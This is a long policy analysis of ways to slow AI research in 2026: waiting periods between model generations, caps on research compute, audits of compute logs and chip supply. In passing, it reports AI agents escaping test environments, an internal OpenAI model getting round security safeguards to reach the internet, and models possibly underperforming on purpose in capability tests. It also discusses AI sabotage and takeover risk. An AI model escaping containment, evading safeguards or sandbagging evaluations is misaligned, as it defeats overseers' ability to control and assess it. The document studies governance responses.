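Developers with fewer chips can make large gains too. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Developers that copy the leaders still need to run experiments. Epoch AI notes that companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

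### Chips to run the researchers

Automated researchers need chips to run on as well as chips to test their ideas on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the chips they run on and holds their number fixed. AI then supplies more research labour only by becoming more efficient, so that each chip does more research. AI must also learn to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will hold up the rest. The feedback loop accelerates only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough.

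Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research input, just above the threshold of one, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The loop accelerated in 49% of simulations that drew each parameter from a range based on published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability.

The model excludes, by design, the compute needed for experiments and training. Including a shortage of experiments would presumably lower the 49%, but nobody can say by how much, because the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is as uncertain as it was in 2025. Tadepalli, citing Whitfill and Wu, describes the available estimates as ranging from no substitution to easy substitution.

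### Who decides how the chips are used

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in a year to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. A November 2026 update in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives more recent growth of 2.6-fold in a year, or about 8% a month. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. In the CES formula the ceiling is proportional to *K*, so it rises as fast as the stock if experiments keep the same share of the chips.

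Neither money nor a change in the law could add much to the stock of chips this month, because the extra chips don't exist yet. To that extent, the delay is physical. But no single company is close to using all of the stock. OpenAI's research and training used about a twentieth of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied AI developers together used less than half.

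A company can get more chips for research without anyone making new ones, by outbidding other users for existing chips. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

A company can also free up chips for experiments by using fewer to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute evenly between the two uses in 2025, after giving research and training the larger share the year before. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. The balance can also change within a day. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours.

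Companies have limited freedom to move chips from serving customers to running experiments. Customers bring in revenue that helps pay for the chips, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference that the world won't have enough compute to meet demand (Big Technology, *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that developers may also have no control over the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run the developers' models for cloud customers. Still, most of the waiting for chips inside a leading company is organisational delay, because the company has chosen how to divide the chips it has. A government could override that choice by reserving chips for research it wants or by capping the share that goes to AI development.

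How much a cap would slow progress depends on σ. In the CES formula with equal weights and ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), halving the compute for experiments slows progress by about 30% with today's labour and by 43% with a thousand times as much. With Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ = 2.58, the same cut slows progress by 27% with today's labour and by less than 1% with a thousand times as much. The uncertainty about σ therefore matters little for a cap imposed now but a great deal for one imposed after AI has taken over the research. If the cap also halved the number of chips that run the AI researchers, and those researchers supplied nearly all the labour, the pace of progress would halve whatever the value of σ, because both inputs would halve.

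## Approval rules and waiting periods between AI models

Training runs and chip shortages delay research regardless of the law, but some delays exist only because someone requires them. A government can require a model to be tested before customers can use it, or bar a company's researchers from using a new model for some weeks. Such a wait is a policy delay if a law or official order requires it, and an organisational delay if the company imposes it on itself.

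### What governments can already do

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

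In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So outsiders can't tell how long a review usually takes or what a model must do to pass.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so these powers cause a delay only when the Commission uses them. They may not apply to unreleased models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent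 hacks* (October 2026) reports that, after AI agents at the two companies got out of their test environments, some lawyers argued that the law's research exemption covers such testing.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and that none would override stronger state laws.

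Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* describes the version Trahan first introduced, which she has since revised. That version would have required any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit transparency and incident reports to the government. It also provided for independent audits and an emergency authority.

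The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. If a new generation of models arrives every three months, six generations would pass in that time.

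### From testing releases to slowing research

Amodei's proposals changed a good deal during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a testing regime like the one for aircraft, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the risks the tests would cover: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

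By September, Amodei was more worried about what happens before release. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore called for pacing, which means limiting how fast the most capable models improve without stopping work on them. Under the three-step plan, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and companies would agree on common limits, and those governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

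Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. They check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. The idea comes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators in September and has since begun working with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The White House AI task force has given developers of the most capable models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

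At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause and set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a leading model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases, and it would hold back models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities.

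The remaining principle is a speed limit that would bar anyone, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a new model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that safety and security staff may still use the new model during those two weeks.

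*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, had already suggested a much longer wait. One of its tentative options would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. One of the group's reasons is that the rule would delay the day when an AI is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

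### Public release and internal use

A rule that delays internal use of a model lengthens generation time, but a rule that delays only public release does not. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and immediately uses it to build a successor, which takes 90 days. A 30-day release review keeps the first model from customers until 31 March, but the successor is still ready on 30 May. If the rule instead keeps the company's own researchers from using the model for 30 days, and they wait for it before starting, the successor is ready on 29 June.

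A release review could speed up research at first. Until the review ended, the company could run experiments on the chips it had set aside to serve the new model to customers. A long review would eventually slow research by cutting the revenue that pays for chips.

Release rules make sense as protection against customers who would misuse a model, but they do little about what a model does inside the company that built it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model, with no customer involved, got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

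Anthropic now has both kinds of delay in place. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. Under the 14-day rule, its researchers could still use such a model to build the next one after two weeks, even if the company never released it to customers.

### How many generations fit into a year

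If training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow six successive models a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. In practice, training adds time after each wait. The table gives the number of generations per year when each new model can help build the next only after its waiting period ends. The 12-day column uses the rough minimum training time for a run of a million one-second steps.

| Wait before a model may help | Instant training | 12 days of training | 90 days of training |
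|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 30 | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 26 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Nine months | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

If training a model takes three months, Amodei's proposal would reduce the number of generations from four a year to about two. If companies learn to train a model in 12 days, a 90-day wait would reduce the number from 30 a year to fewer than four. The wait also sets a minimum time for each generation, which rules out a singularity by Ord's theorem.

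Halving the number of model generations doesn't halve the pace of research, because research continues during a waiting period with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits using the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In their simulations, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

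How much less useful an older model is depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a model's usefulness for research doubles every six months. A model that is 60 days older is then 79% as useful as the newest one, and the company loses little by waiting. If usefulness doubles every month, the older model is only a quarter as useful. The AI Futures Project therefore expects a rule based on age to have its largest effect when AI is improving fastest. It hopes that people who doubt AI will ever improve that fast won't mind the rule, since it would have little effect on them if they are right.

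Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the delays to two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These medians have wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, so these figures and Gould and Bostock's come from the same family of models and are not independent evidence.

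Even so, these delays are far shorter than Amodei hoped for. The September essay argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes a cruder calculation that Anthropic's own commitment would add 84 days in total if the dangerous period lasts for six more generations of Claude, with a 14-day wait for each.

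Anthropic's other voluntary delay would have even less effect. The company has put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Lifland estimates that this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. The true figure may be slightly higher.

### Ways to weaken a waiting period

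A company can train one model during the previous model's waiting period. Suppose training and waiting each take 90 days. Model B starts training on the day model A is finished, with help from A's predecessor. When B is finished, A's waiting period is over and A can help build model C. The company still produces a new model every 90 days, each with help from the model two places before it. Each chain of models that help build one another gains only two models a year, as the rule intends, but researchers can immediately use everything they learn along the way in the next training run.

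A company could also avoid the waiting period by releasing small updates. If the rule applies only to models at least 10% more capable than the last, eight updates of 9% each would almost double the model's capability without triggering a wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that went through the full waiting period. The second update would then be 19% more capable than that model, so the wait would apply.

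That remedy needs an agreed measure of capability. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, perhaps with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. Counting the calculations used in training would be simpler, but a rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026, judging by figures Anthropic's chief architect disclosed.

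The nine-month rule avoids this problem because it depends on age and covers models of every size, but somebody has to decide how old a model is. If fine-tuning a year-old model restarts the waiting period, even a safety fix puts the model out of use for nine months. Otherwise, a company can keep adding new training to an old model and use the result immediately. Neither option covers improvements to scaffolding, which leave the model unchanged.

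Companies and regulators could also dispute the purpose of the work. The AI Futures Project would ideally let new models do testing, monitoring and safety research during the wait, and would drop these exceptions if companies abused them. But safety research often produces insights that also make models more capable, and the company knows far more than the regulator about whether its work is aimed at safety or capability.

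A rule that covers only a company's own staff leaves a further gap, because a rival with customer access can use the new model for AI research while the company that made it is still waiting. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes these internal-only waits from uniform ones that also cover outside users. Amodei's wording would close this gap on paper, because it forbids anyone from using the new model to improve future frontier models. Enforcing that against millions of customers would be much harder than against one company's research staff.

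### Capture, arbitrary power and weak tests

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for instance by asking for procedures only the largest firms can afford. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

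The waiting period is an odd tool for regulatory capture, since it most burdens the company whose newest model improves most on its previous one. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes two more of Amodei's positions: that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued.

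The objection is stronger against the testing regime, because companies know their models better than any official does and can pressure the people who assess them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups called for binding government standards and for independent audits before models are used inside or outside companies. Companies would then no longer write the standards, but officials would still depend on them for much of the evidence.

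Officials could also abuse the power to block a model. In a commentary on an earlier bill, LawAI objects to the government using legal powers not designed for advanced AI, without due process for the company affected. It wants legislation to fix this as soon as possible. Amodei asks for a well-defined procedure that rules out secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still give government the power rather than trust companies to weigh public risks against their own profits.

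Numerical rules leave less room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for limits on compute, which apply equally to every leading company, but the argument also applies to a fixed waiting period. An official who lets one company use a model after 30 days when the law requires 90 has plainly broken the rule. In Amodei's version, however, an agency would decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable and whether to extend the wait, so officials would still have some discretion.

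It is also unclear whether anyone can test these models well enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and concluded that most of what the proposal needed to work did not yet exist. Under that proposal, the evaluator could not block a release. Companies might also train a model to do badly on tests of its research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks and seeing whether its scores jump.

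A waiting period depends less on good tests than an approval rule does, because the model doesn't have to pass any. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes such speed limits from safety gates, which hold a model back until it meets a standard. Someone who distrusts the standards can still support a speed limit, since it gives cyberdefenders and legislators time to react. Leicht also expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, and to shut down a laboratory or ban new models outright if nobody has prepared a better policy.

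### The five tests

If the danger is AI speeding up its own development, a release review doesn't work as a safety brake, because it doesn't affect the step that limits research. A required wait before a company uses a new model internally affects that step to the extent that AI is doing the work. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. During a wait the company can still use its previous model, so it loses only the newest model's advantage over that one, which is a small part of that gain today. It would lose more once AI did nearly all the research.

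The Commerce Department's June order shows how quickly a government can stop a release. An internal wait matters only once the next leading model is finished. If Anthropic begins its next main training run in January 2027 and the run takes three months, that model's 14-day wait will fall in April.

Release rules are hard to evade secretly because the public can see when a company starts selling a model. A company could evade an internal waiting period in all the ways described above, so the value of that wait depends on how a law prevents them. A voluntary wait is weaker still. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone, and Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. A law that bound both companies would remove part of that disadvantage, but not the part that comes from foreign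 rivals.

To verify an internal waiting period, someone has to be able to see what happens inside the company. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job. For work done by AI, the log would identify the model and any research jobs it launched. An auditor could then search for jobs that a model started during its waiting period, and embedded evaluators could investigate doubtful cases. The checks would have to be frequent, because with quarterly reports a company could violate a 60-day waiting period for its full length before anyone read about it.

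Release reviews and internal waits delay different benefits. A release review keeps a finished model from everyone who would have used it well, as the June order did for 19 days. An internal wait lets doctors, programmers and security staff use the new model immediately and delays only the improvements the next model would bring. Under the nine-month rule, the public would normally get each model months before the company's own AI researchers could use it, so outsiders would have time to discover what it can do before those researchers used it to build anything stronger.

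## Caps on the computing power used to improve AI

A waiting period restricts which models a company may use for research. A government could also limit the computing power used for that research by capping the share of a company's chips devoted to it. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety work, or leave them idle.

### The August proposals

The AI Futures Project set out two versions of this idea in August 2026, after spending most of a week devising ways to slow the leading American companies. The simpler one was a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. An auditor would only have to check whether any training or experiments were taking place, without judging how much was too much. The group saw the pause as a stopgap until the government had rules under which training could resume.

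The second version would let some research continue. At least 70% of a company's compute would serve customers and at least 25% would go to safety work, leaving no more than 5% for making models more capable. The company would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. Auditors could then check that a project had been published without having to judge whether it was about safety. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would be revealing it to competitors. The group also wanted the government to measure the capabilities of the leading models and adjust the minimum shares as those capabilities changed.

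Others have suggested milder rules that start later. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that the government set danger thresholds for particular kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety. ptd (2026) proposes in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that companies promise a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work at about 210, so the promise would take effect very late. ptd admits that it isn't enough but thinks companies might agree to it.

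### How the November plan works

A cap is useless if nobody knows what the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen therefore begin their plan of November 2026 with measurement.

First, the company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the number of chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For an experiment, it also records the code, the data, the AI agent that started the experiment and any further jobs the experiment launched. When a finished model answers requests, the company records which model it was, how much text it processed and whether any of that text will later be used for training. The company attaches a transcript unless it has promised the customer not to keep one.

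AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Research on capabilities includes experimenting with algorithms and data, producing training data, training stronger models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. The company also estimates how many of its chips are idle because they are spares, out of service or newly installed.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so the company converts all chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Suppose a company has 100,000 old chips and 100,000 new ones that are four times as fast. If it uses all the new ones for research, research accounts for half the chips but 80% of the compute.

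The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. Projects that use more compute would be more likely to be chosen. An independent auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen would first put the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of leading developers, then move it to a document in which false statements bring real liability, such as a company's financial disclosures.

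Once these measurements are in place, the company moves compute away from capability research. The table gives Dean and Larsen's illustration, which doesn't describe any particular company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
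| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The plan also gives totals of 66% and 20% for capabilities, apparently because these include customer conversations that the company reuses as training data. Adding the extra points brings both columns to 100%.

### A delay of about a year

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That cap is somewhat stricter than the one in their illustration.

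Other researchers' formulas suggest that a year is plausible. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Cutting research compute from 64% of the total to 15% leaves 23% of it. Since 0.23^0.45 is about 0.52, research would run at roughly half speed with the same labour. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies nearly the same slowdown.

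If a cap halved the speed of AI research, a year's worth of research would take two years. The AI Futures Project thinks full automation of AI research is roughly a year away. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every forecaster in the group expected that an AI system able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. If that forecast is right, the cap would delay full automation by about a year. The delay would be longer if full automation is further away, and shorter if it is closer.

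The cap would slow research more as AI took over the work, because Dean and Larsen also count the chips that run AI researchers toward it. If AI did all the research and the company cut both those chips and the chips for experiments to 23% of their former number, research would slow to about 23% of its former pace, whatever the elasticity of substitution.

Tadepalli gives another reason to expect a large effect. METR estimated that AI itself caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. But a company has a strong incentive to give more chips to researchers who get more done. After allowing for those chips, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half, and concludes that this favours rules restricting research compute.

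Dean and Larsen think a one-year delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to negotiate a longer-lasting agreement, such as Plan A, their group's proposal for an international slowdown, or Plan S, proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so he ought to value a one-year delay more than its designers do, but he prefers to block particular models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities.

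Even so, a year is much longer than the two to five months Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day waiting period. Lifland and romeo consider caps about as good as waiting rules, or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting rule has more long-term benefits.

### Why a fixed share loosens

A cap set as a percentage lets the computing power used for research grow with the company's total stock of chips. In the table, the stock starts at 100 units and doubles every six months, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute grew in the year to mid-2026. The last column gives the share that would keep research at its initial 15 units.

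| Month | Total compute | Research at 64% | Research at 15% | Share that holds research at 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64 | 15 | 15% |
| 6 | 200 | 128 | 30 | 7.5% |
| 12 | 400 | 256 | 60 | 3.8% |
| 18 | 800 | 512 | 120 | 1.9% |

After a year under the cap, the company has almost as much research compute as it had before the cap began. If its stock of chips grew only 2.6-fold a year, as the world's does, regaining that level would take about 18 months. The company is still far behind where it would have been without a cap, but the research that worried the government is again running at close to its original scale.

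Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works out how much delay this growth removes. In Gan's model, capability *F* advances at the pace

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

where *K* is the company's total compute, *x* is the share in capability research, φ(*F*) is how good a model of capability *F* is at research, and ε is how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets ε at one half. With total compute doubling every six months, research capacity, (*xK*)^ε, then doubles every twelve. Full-speed development from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts takes 18 months by assumption.

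Each level of capability requires a fixed total of accumulated research capacity. At full speed, the total accumulated by month *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18. A company that halves its research share accumulates capacity only 1/√2 times as fast, so it finishes when 2^(*t*/12) − 1 reaches 1.83 × √2, or 2.59. That is at month 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute did not grow, halving the share would make development take √2 times as long, a delay of 7.5 months.

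The same formula gives a delay of about nine months for Dean and Larsen's cut from 64% to 15%, or 19 months without growth. Nine months is close to Dean and Larsen's own estimate, but the two figures aren't fully independent because Gan takes the 18-month schedule from the AI Futures Project.

Better algorithms further weaken the cap by letting the permitted chips run more experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that algorithms improved threefold per year in the past. At that rate, the same chips could run three times as many experiments on models of a given capability after one year. A research cap slows this improvement inside the company, but the company can still copy methods from uncapped competitors or published papers.

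A regulator could counter both kinds of growth by lowering the permitted share on a schedule, or by capping research compute in H100-equivalents instead of as a percentage. The August proposal would adjust the shares according to measured capability, which would also account for better algorithms. But the measurements would rise only after the company already had the more capable model.

### Research under another name

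A company under a cap has a strong incentive to describe its capability research as something else, and safety work is an easy label to use. For example, a technique that detects errors in a model's reasoning might expose deception, but it might also make the model much better at mathematics. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This would stop companies from using the safety label to avoid the cap, but useful safety work would have to compete with ordinary research for a small allowance of computing power. The August rule avoids having to classify research by requiring publication, but any capability gains would then spread to everyone.

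Serving customers is harder to deal with because it uses so much of the compute. If a company sells a programming agent and trains its next model on customers' sessions, the chips that run those sessions both earn revenue and produce training data. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, 19% of the compute serves customers, and the sessions reused for training account for about 2 percentage points of that. If customers' share rose to 51% and the company reused the same fraction, those sessions would account for about 5 points, a third of a 15% cap. The logs therefore record whether each conversation is used for training.

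Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that outside customers could use a company's model for AI research and then return the results to the company. A company could also use a competitor's model for its own research. Two capped companies could do much of their research on each other's chips, and each would record the other's research as customer service. If a company has promised not to keep transcripts, an auditor can't read the conversations to check whether they were research.

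Dean and Larsen say the loopholes that worry them most are misclassified research and research run on chips outside the company. Neither requires anyone to lie outright. Managers who need a lower number will tend to favour whichever definition produces it, and staff may do the same without telling them. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state that the company did no such research. A chief executive who could be liable for a false statement would have good reason to investigate before signing.

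### Chips outside the count

An auditor has to confirm that the chips in the log did what the log records and that the company didn't use other chips. The second task is difficult because, as Epoch AI found, most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading developers. A company could pay a partner to run experiments in a rented data centre abroad, and those jobs would never appear in the company's own logs.

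Epoch AI publishes estimates of the total compute of five leading developers, with a range of uncertainty for each. Outside estimates like these can expose a large discrepancy in the compute a developer reports, but they aren't precise enough to reveal a gap of 5%. If OpenAI hid 5% of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it would have 85,000 for secret research, enough to run 170 experiments at once with 500 chips each.

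The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says people can verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. Checking that chips are really serving customers is harder, at least if a government wants to do it quickly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* says it is an open question whether this is feasible, because its author knows of no prototype that meets the standards needed to slow training substantially.

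Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would put it under so much pressure. With stronger auditing, they think they could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap could actually be using 21%. By Tadepalli's formula, its research would then run about 16% faster than it would at 15%, so most of the slowdown would remain. Under the August limit of 5%, the same error would more than double the compute available for research. A very strict cap therefore needs much better auditing than a moderate one. A complete pause is an exception, because any training run would violate it.

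### Applying the brake to installed chips

As a safety measure, a cap has the advantage of limiting the chips used to run experiments and, increasingly, to run the AI systems that do the research thinking. A rule that only postponed training runs would let developers keep using those chips to improve the software. Lifland warns that unused improvements would then accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumed, and that spies could steal them in the meantime.

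Unlike a freeze on new chip factories, a cap can also take effect almost at once, because the company stops some jobs and starts others on chips already installed. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose some form of pacing today with very little setup, though careful logs and audits would take longer. Some machines may suit the change better than others. Gan notes that Anthropic's stock-market filing describes its compute as one interchangeable pool, but also warns that leased or dedicated equipment could prove a poor fit if the company's needs changed.

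The same flexibility makes the cap easy to reverse. The company keeps buying chips while the cap is in force and can reassign any of them to research when it ends. In the example where compute doubles every six months, lifting a 15% cap after 18 months and returning to the old 64% share would raise research compute from 120 units to 512 within days. A government could prevent this jump by raising the cap gradually, but only if it still had the power to enforce one.

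Customers would benefit from a cap at first. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, customers' share of the compute grows 2.7-fold, which should mean cheaper or faster service from existing models. But better models would arrive later, as would any medical or scientific advances that depend on them.

Gan considers taking compute for safety research from customers instead of from capability research. In the main scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, doing this early lowers the chance to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also slows research. But the scenario assumes that capability research uses half of the compute. When it uses more than about 64%, taking the next chip from capability research hurts customers less than taking it from them directly.

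Anthropic may be near that threshold. Gan calculates from the company's 2026 accounts that at most 27–38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers, which leaves at least 62–73% for everything else. Some of that remainder went to safety and other internal work, so capability research received less than the full amount. Verified disclosures would show how much it received, and companies could begin publishing them before any government had decided on a cap.

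## Building chip factories

A cap on research compute restricts chips that companies already have, but how many more they can buy in 2029 or 2030 depends on factories that chipmakers have yet to finish. C.C. Wei, who runs Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of advanced chips, told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, and that there were no shortcuts (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Yet at least some of the wait for TSMC's second Arizona plant had been a business decision. In January, the company moved the start of production there from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

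### From an empty site to saleable chips

The table gives rough durations for each step. They overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total.

| Step | Rough duration |
|---|---|
| Permits in the United States | 6 to 18 months for air quality, often the slowest |
| Design, building and clean rooms | 19 months in Taiwan including permits, up to twice that in the United States |
| Ordering the scarcest machines | a year or more, while the building goes up |
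| Qualifying the production line once the machines are in | up to a year |
| One wafer's passage through the factory | three to four months |
| Growth to full output | one to two years |

The search for a site has no typical length. A factory needs a large plot with very little vibration, about five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Chipmakers often buy more land than they need at first so that they don't have to search again for the next factory. TSMC has bought a second large plot in Arizona.

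American chipmakers need permits for air pollution, waste water, hazardous waste and building work, mostly from state and local offices. A 2017 White House report, which VerWey cites, found that air permits could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. The federal Environmental Protection Agency has since set itself a target of six months.

Builders then put up the shell and the clean rooms, where filters keep out dust that would ruin the chips. Meanwhile the chipmaker orders its machines, which account for over 80% of the total cost according to *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* by Exyte, a company that builds such factories. The scarcest machines use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Each machine fills 40 freight containers and has usually taken a year or more to arrive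 after being ordered.

After installing the machines, engineers can need up to a year to qualify the production lines and increase output, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). They have to get hundreds of steps working together well enough that most of the chips are usable. Customers must also check that their designs work on the new line.

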